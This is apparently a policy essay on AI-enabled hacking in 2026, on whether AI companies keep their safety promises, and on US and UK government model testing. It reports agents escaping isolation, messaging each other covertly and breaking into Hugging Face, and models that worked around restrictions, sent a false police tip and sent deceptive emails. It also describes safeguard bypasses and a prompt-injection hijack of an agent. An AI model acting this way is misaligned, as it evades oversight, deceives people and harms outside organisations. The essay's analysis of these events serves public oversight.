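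Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally built for security testing, with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because attackers could be using AI in more of their attacks without carrying out many more attacks overall.

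AI's role in the British case is fairly well established, since the NCSC helps organisations respond to attacks and identified the software involved. But it found nothing new in the weaknesses that the attackers exploited. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The software was also noisy and therefore easy to detect. These attacks look much more like ordinary hacking done at high speed than like the original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy.

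The rise in reported breaches in Japan is more striking, but the evidence that AI caused it is weaker. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (November 2026), an article on the news site Nippon.com. That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month. People think AI was involved in many of the breaches, but the number of reports could also have jumped because one widely used product had a flaw, or because companies discovered older break-ins at about the same time.

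On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. The FBI directly links these campaigns to AI, so its warning is firmer evidence of AI use than the Japanese numbers. But attackers can target a power company without breaking into its systems, so the warning is better evidence of what they are attempting than of the damage they have done.

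AI helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. According to The Next Web, security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass attacks. There is no comparable evidence that the attackers used AI.

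Together, these cases are good evidence that criminals have a use for the new models. None of them was a disaster on the scale that supporters of mandatory evaluation fear, and the best documented attacks didn't need a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

### The comparison with fuzzers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI hacking tools to help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers did. Developers could run fuzzers on their own code before attackers did.

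Much of what happened in 2026 fits this comparison. Defenders used Mythos Preview first. Major technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand in October alone. That total somewhat exaggerates the danger, because the project counts almost any bug that could affect security. AISI also spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems.

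Once a software flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Publishing the fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install it can become less safe for a time. AI has greatly shortened the search for flaws and can help write fixes, but installation can still be slow. A hospital, for example, may have to wait for a quiet weekend to restart its machines.

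Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had completely fixed only 54 per cent of flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took less than one day. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after that result, the NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Most organisations are far from doing that.

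Defenders also have less freedom to let AI act by itself. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's server, but if the defender's own agent crashes it while trying to protect it, the defender has caused the damage. Chismon doesn't think autonomous defence is mature enough to rely on yet.

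The comparison with fuzzers therefore works well for companies such as Mozilla, which have skilled staff and can send a fix to millions of users automatically, but badly for a small water company running old equipment that its supplier no longer updates. The Astra models also went further than any fuzzer by carrying out the attack on Zero Energy as well as finding a way in. AI may still favour defenders once developers have fixed the flaws in most old code, but that could take years, and attackers can use the models in the meantime.

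### How long before anyone can download the same ability

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the lag was six to seven months for hacking in particular.

By AISI's estimate, a model comparable to the April version of Mythos Preview would become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. One comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, would follow between mid-March and mid-June 2027. These dates are rough because the lag is an average over past models, and a single developer could easily be early or late. The NCSC's report of more attacks from September onwards fits the first date range, but the attacks it described were simple enough for weaker open-weight models to have carried out.

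A lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete still doubles every 4.7 months, an open-weight model six and a half months behind the leader can complete tasks about two fifths as long. But faster progress at the leading companies doesn't postpone the date when today's best ability becomes freely available.

Defenders can learn from testing before release which capabilities are coming, but testing can't keep those capabilities contained, because other developers will reach them whatever the first company decides. Mark Warner's bills would give 21 or 45 days of early access. That is short compared with the four to seven months other developers take to catch up, so most of the preparation time comes from that lag. An early test is valuable mainly because defenders can use its results to decide which systems to repair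 first.

Closed models aren't perfectly safe during those months either, because criminals already buy resold access and clever users can sometimes get round safeguards. Some defences also take longer to prepare than others. Four to seven months is enough to repair a browser and probably enough to take a forgotten server offline, but not enough to replace the cryptography in every bank, phone and government office.

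The lag also depends on rivals having to build a comparable model themselves. A thief who copied a model's weights would have its full abilities at once, without the safeguards that a company can enforce on its own servers. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their December announcement that they had tightened security around their most capable models.

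## Whether companies keep their own safety promises

No law required Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, or Anthropic and OpenAI to tighten their security in December. Such choices are good evidence for self-regulation only if companies also keep their promises when doing so is expensive. The record since 2023 is mixed. Clear cases of broken promises are rare, partly because many promises are vague and companies can rewrite them.

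### How the companies score

The most detailed scoring covers the oldest promises, the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. For each of the 16 signatories, they looked for documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showing that it met each item. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and item. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

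OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. The average was 53 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13. Companies did well on promises that already suited their business, such as describing what their models can do, which all 16 did. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was about 17 per cent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but its scores for individual companies are too low to produce that.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of danger that the commitments name.

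A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, so the company may have kept it without getting credit. This matters most for security, because publishing details of defences helps thieves. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse there impossible to detect. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the promises.

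Vagueness is a bigger problem in the safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power is a bit harsh, but a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so firmer promises are clearly possible.

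Stelling and colleagues graded companies' safety promises but did not assess whether companies kept them, and often nobody could check. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

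The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' behaviour as well as their documents. Seven reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a company survey. On a scale where 4 is an A and 2 is a C, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

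The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and some of its reviewers are well-known critics of the industry, so another panel might have given higher grades. The ranking is more trustworthy than the grades, because Wang and colleagues also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top using a very different method.

The companies at the bottom matter at least as much, since someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the least careful developer. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published no safety framework. xAI has one, but the reviewers found no procedure linking alarming test results to release decisions.

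SB 53 made large developers' frameworks enforceable in January 2026. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published about a year after SB 53 passed, is more hopeful. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, and the other contributors treat the law as a way to collect evidence for later laws. They set out to guide the officials who implement it rather than to grade companies, but they say California needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. One contributor now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the incident reports.

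### Promises that companies rewrote

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less. But the most important framework revisions of 2025 and 2026 had more to do with competition than with fines.

OpenAI's revision came first, in April 2025. The company had previously said that it would not release a model whose risk was above "medium". Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version OpenAI could release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained the revision partly by arguing that safety will depend more on real-world safeguards as models become more capable.

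That is a reasonable defence of the first change, since a capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without any, but it doesn't explain the exception for rivals. The usual argument for that exception is that a second dangerous model adds less harm than the first. OpenAI also promised to announce any use of the exception and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival's model was similar enough, and if other companies adopted the same exception, one reckless release could allow all of them to loosen their rules.

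According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI also stopped testing how persuasive its models are, although recent ones had reached "medium" risk. It said it would deal with persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. It also added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, considered the new version much better on the danger from misaligned models inside the company, but objected that it generally left out how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

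In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU. It includes a section on harmful manipulation, a risk that overlaps with persuasion and that the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess. A legal requirement seems to have restored part of a practice that OpenAI had abandoned when it was voluntary.

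Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the most significant update so far.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first, according to a passage from the policy that PC Gamer quoted, was that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The second reason, Firstpost reported, was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety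 proposals had made little progress at the federal level.

In exchange, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added a published roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports, and outside review of those reports. These make Anthropic's decisions easier to criticise, but a reviewer who finds the risk too high can't make the company stop.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic can reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and its worry about being the only company to pause is serious. But it already had competitors when it first promised to pause in 2023, and such a promise is useful only if the company keeps it even when pausing would hurt the company.

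Google DeepMind had raised the same worry a year earlier, in the framework it published in February 2025. It warned that it might not adopt the safeguards unless other companies adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do society much less good if only one company uses them. It later extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used internally. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind for these additions but lists it, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, among the companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release over senior executives' objections.

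These companies are in effect offering to be careful if their rivals are too. Such an offer achieves little by itself, because each company can wait for another to go first. The reasons they give are therefore a strong argument for a rule that covers everyone.

### What OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face

Companies rewrite their safety frameworks deliberately, but safety failures can also be unintended. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost track of its own agents, which then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

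In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents running on these models had separate tasks, and OpenAI had given many of them no internet access and no way to contact each other. Some agents still started leaving messages for others in a shared store of software packages, and found a way to reach the internet through it. By early July they were using the store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but the people in charge did not understand that agents had been cooperating. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests, and the agents soon got back online and in touch with each other.

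The break-in arose from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. Agents looked for solutions on other companies' computers, including Hugging Face's. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

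The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer, but they had read a public description of the test and were trying to satisfy an extra check that OpenAI's version didn't include.

An unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Others wrote in their reasoning that they were probably outside the task's limits, but continued.

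| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message system and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team starts dealing with the broken package store |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
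| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company stopped the agents on its own servers and told law enforcement. OpenAI quickly announced its part, a day after making the connection. OpenAI's worst failures came earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on, including the one on 27 June.

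OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI believes the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The tests also lacked many of the protections OpenAI gives its public products, partly because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do.

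It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke a promise, because its framework covers misaligned models inside the company but doesn't specify how reliable its safeguards must be. California decided that SB 53, the state's main AI safety law, did not require OpenAI to tell officials that its agents had broken into another company, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the incidents that companies must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe.

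A UN panel of 40 experts wrote its first brief about the incident. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

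Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Their view is more useful for judging self-regulation because, whatever its models were inclined to do, OpenAI chose which safeguards to run. But misalignment, the panel's concern, affects how long ordinary precautions will be enough, because an agent that understands a safeguard may be able to plan around it.

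OpenAI has since isolated its test machines more thoroughly. It also requires software to monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

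### Anthropic's late discovery and OpenAI's dismissals

Anthropic ranks above OpenAI in the safety index, but it has also been slow to notice what its models were doing. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, much as OpenAI's agents had.

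In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in response to its findings.

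The police are right that the delay matters more than the tip, because a company that takes two months to find a harmless mistake could take as long to find a dangerous one. The delay also came in the same summer as the Hugging Face attack, when every lab had reason to check what its models were doing online.

On the day Anthropic published its report, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of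 the job. According to the Associated Press, the three wrote in a letter that they feared how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. A company may protect confidential information, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule with good motives. Even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate, the dismissals could do harm, because outside evaluators depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, so it does not cover reports to METR.

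### When companies held back

Companies have also been more cautious than the law required. Apart from withholding Mythos Preview, the most expensive example is probably OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company wrote that this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It had separately paused work on its Astra model after the model passed a critical threshold for hacking, according to a headline listed in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

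Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had paused some of its training at about the same time. That is some evidence that a company will pause when a rival does, at least after an accident that frightens both. But neither pause bound xAI, Meta or DeepSeek, and both were temporary. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, less than three months after describing it as an upcoming model.

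Companies have also been fairly open about incidents. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that included embarrassing details about the warnings it had missed, though it would have struggled to keep the attack secret because Hugging Face had already announced it. Anthropic's October report is better evidence of voluntary candour, because a tip in a police spam folder might never have been noticed otherwise. More companies have also started answering outsiders' questions. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading developers took part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in 2025.

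Outside evaluators have also had real access, but on terms the companies set. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune, OpenAI let them examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week included most of the attack but not the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did at the height of the attack, but must rely mainly on OpenAI to learn how the company let it begin.

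Self-interest explains much of this restraint, since a company has reason to spend on caution only up to its own share of the possible damage. In July OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, so the pause protected OpenAI's property as well as everyone else's. Keeping the promise to stop development if a model became too dangerous, by contrast, would mostly benefit outsiders, while the company lost ground to its rivals. Leading companies have weakened that promise while accepting more outside review, which is a much smaller sacrifice.

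Withholding Mythos Preview fits this explanation less well. Anthropic paid for Project Glasswing and gave up public sales, mainly to protect other people's software. It also gained publicity and closer ties with large customers, but it risked letting a rival catch up in the meantime, as OpenAI did. The example shows that a company will sometimes pay to protect outsiders, but it is much weaker evidence that every company would, or that Anthropic would do so again if a competitor were further ahead.

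Defenders of self-regulation can fairly point out that a company bears more of the damage it causes when its reputation suffers too. OpenAI changed its practices within weeks of an embarrassing incident, faster than any legislature could have acted. But the concern for reputation had most of its effect after the agents had broken in. That delay is tolerable when the damage is limited to some stolen credentials and test data, and much less tolerable for an attack on a power grid.

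GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for hacking, shows how much now depends on a company's own judgement. OpenAI's rules before April 2025 would have allowed it to release such a model only if it judged that safeguards had reduced the risk to "medium". The restricted public version may well be safe enough, but OpenAI wrote the old rule, replaced it, and decided that the model met the new one.

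## Whether governments can test models well

The main reason to want a government tester is that it has no stake in whether OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra. It still needs enough skill, money and access to find what the company missed, and enough independence from politicians for its findings to be taken seriously. The American and British testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, have differed greatly in both capacity and independence.

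### What CAISI and AISI do

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page under the centre's newest name, lists its duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and assessing foreign models. Unusually for a safety tester, the centre must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

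Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not make the test results public and left out other frontier developers. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the president's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Companies do not have to act on CAISI's findings.

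CAISI has about $15 million this year, part of it a loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. By December, AISI's budget was £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Neither agency can compel companies to do anything, but AISI has more influence inside its own government. It works closely with the NCSC, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

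CAISI's position in Washington is much weaker. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about the ban (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The ban was either temporary or selective, because NIST has since listed assessments of two Chinese models that came out after it began.

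Both bodies have found flaws that companies missed. In 2025 OpenAI let CAISI test ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws that, combined with hidden instructions to the agent, let an attacker take over the agent's machine and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, which led it to restructure them instead of fixing a single flaw.

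The record for 2026 is more one-sided. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, so the lists are better evidence of how much the public learns from CAISI than of the skill of its staff, whom many in Washington rate highly.

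Government testers also make mistakes. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access for hacking tests and turned off some of the models' safeguards. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models invented GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. AISI said the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, and began building the network controls and live monitoring that would have caught them earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same failing that summer, so a public tester isn't automatically more careful than a private one.

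### From the June order to the August framework

The American government made its most important decisions about frontier models in the summer of 2026, mostly without CAISI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on early access to models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government applies export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
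| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for some American organisations; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a few customers |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly |
| 1 August | The White House finishes its voluntary framework |
| 1 September | A non-profit sues to see the framework |

The White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could offer the government up to 30 days of access to a model before giving it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

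Under Trump's order, the director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was dangerous only because it could provide detailed information about biological viruses would fall outside the order. The order does not allow this part to be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval, and it gives nobody a right to sue.

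Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off access to both for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

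The concern turned out to be based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it on models already on sale.

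Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the model spent 19 days offline even though the government's own experts thought the original safeguards were good.

According to Transformer, CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that export-control law fit the case poorly, partly because the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

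OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and planned an ordinary launch on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to only about 20 customers, each of whom the government had to approve, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reported that Lutnick telephoned Altman about the plan for a limited release even after senior officials had heard it. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", Fortune (2026) reported. The broad release came 13 days after the limited one.

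The White House finished the framework on 1 August and went through it with selected companies three days later, but did not publish it. Axios obtained an outline from people briefed on the meetings (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Several officials, rather than a single agency, share responsibility for the review. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

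Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September to make the administration disclose the framework's text and the legal authority behind it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release anything on the framework.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

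In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where Conner works. No single step created a licence, Conner argues there, but the government now sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat a request as optional.

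Some on the right reached the same conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 release that the June order had in practice set up involuntary licensing. In July, the Congressional Research Service still described the order as continuing voluntary oversight, which is an accurate reading of its text.

Conner's description fits what happened to closed models from the leading labs in June and July better than the order's wording does. A company that refused a request in those months would have had good reason to expect its own Friday letter. But the two clear cases come from a single month, open models are exempt, and the government acted against Fable 5 only after its release. A real licence also protects its holder, because the agency has to apply a known standard and can't withdraw its approval without a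 reason. The companies got the restrictions of licensing without that protection, and the public got no assurance that anyone had tested a model whose developer didn't take part.

### Would a statute do better?

Opponents of government testing fear that it will bring delay, political leverage, secrecy and favours for large firms. All four appeared in 2026 even though no law required tests, so the useful comparison is between these improvised controls and a law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

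Testing caused little of the delay. Officials had known about GPT-5.6 for weeks before they restricted it, and outsiders found the Fable 5 bypass after release. A fixed deadline, after which the company could release the model unless the agency objected, would have prevented most of the uncertainty over GPT-5.6. It would help less in a case like Fable 5, because any sensible law would let the agency act on new evidence after a release. The law could still require the agency to explain its decision within days.

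A deadline also does little good if the agency can't finish testing in time. Suppose each of the five companies with CAISI agreements released four important models a year. CAISI's $15 million would then come to $750,000 per model, even if the agency spent it all on testing. Such an agency will either approve models it has barely examined or find excuses to pause the deadline. Congress would therefore have to pay for the tests as well as require them. House members tried to increase CAISI's funding in June but faced a committee ceiling of $20 million, according to Transformer.

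The most serious fear is that governments will use testing as political leverage. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the withdrawal of Fable 5 was partly a continuation of that fight. The government's restriction on OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against a simple grudge, although OpenAI got a negotiated delay and Anthropic got an order. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what its models may output. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly making one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's.

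Written reasons and court review would make that kind of abuse harder but wouldn't prevent it completely. American judges tend to defer to the government on national security. A six-month appeal would also be of little use when rivals can match a model in four to seven months, so the court would need to rule within weeks.

A statute could also entrench the problem by giving every later president a lawful way to block a model, in addition to the existing improvised ways. Most proposals for an appeal overlook this risk. If Congress created a fair procedure but still allowed export controls to be used to block models, an impatient official could use those instead. The Center for American Progress would apply disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to any restriction on a model, whatever authority the government used. A statute would reduce the leverage presidents have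 now if it included that clause, but would probably increase it otherwise.

Secrecy is easier to fix. More than 25 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked the White House to publish the framework. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* gives the best reason for withholding it, which the administration had not given itself. An adversary could learn from published criteria what the government checks and overlooks. But the government could publish who runs a review, which models it covers and how long it takes without revealing any test questions.

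The questions themselves should stay secret, both from spies and from developers, who could train their models to do well on them. AISI already strikes a similar balance by publishing its methods and scores while testing on private networks. A statute requiring CAISI to do the same would also make it harder to silence CAISI, as the administration did in June.

Smaller labs complained mainly that they were not kept informed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), while most smaller and open-source developers were not at the briefings. Companies can plan for a review only if they know what it involves. Some open-model developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, Nolan reported, although others noted that exemption from the review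 could help them catch up. Both effects are plausible, but there is little evidence yet of either.

Publishing the criteria would remove the advantage of companies that helped write them, but a large company could still spread the cost of compliance over far more customers. AEI warns that licensing could protect established firms from competition. A high threshold avoids most of this problem, although a small firm that suddenly caught up would still face the full cost. The agency could pay for the tests itself or charge fees that rise with revenue.

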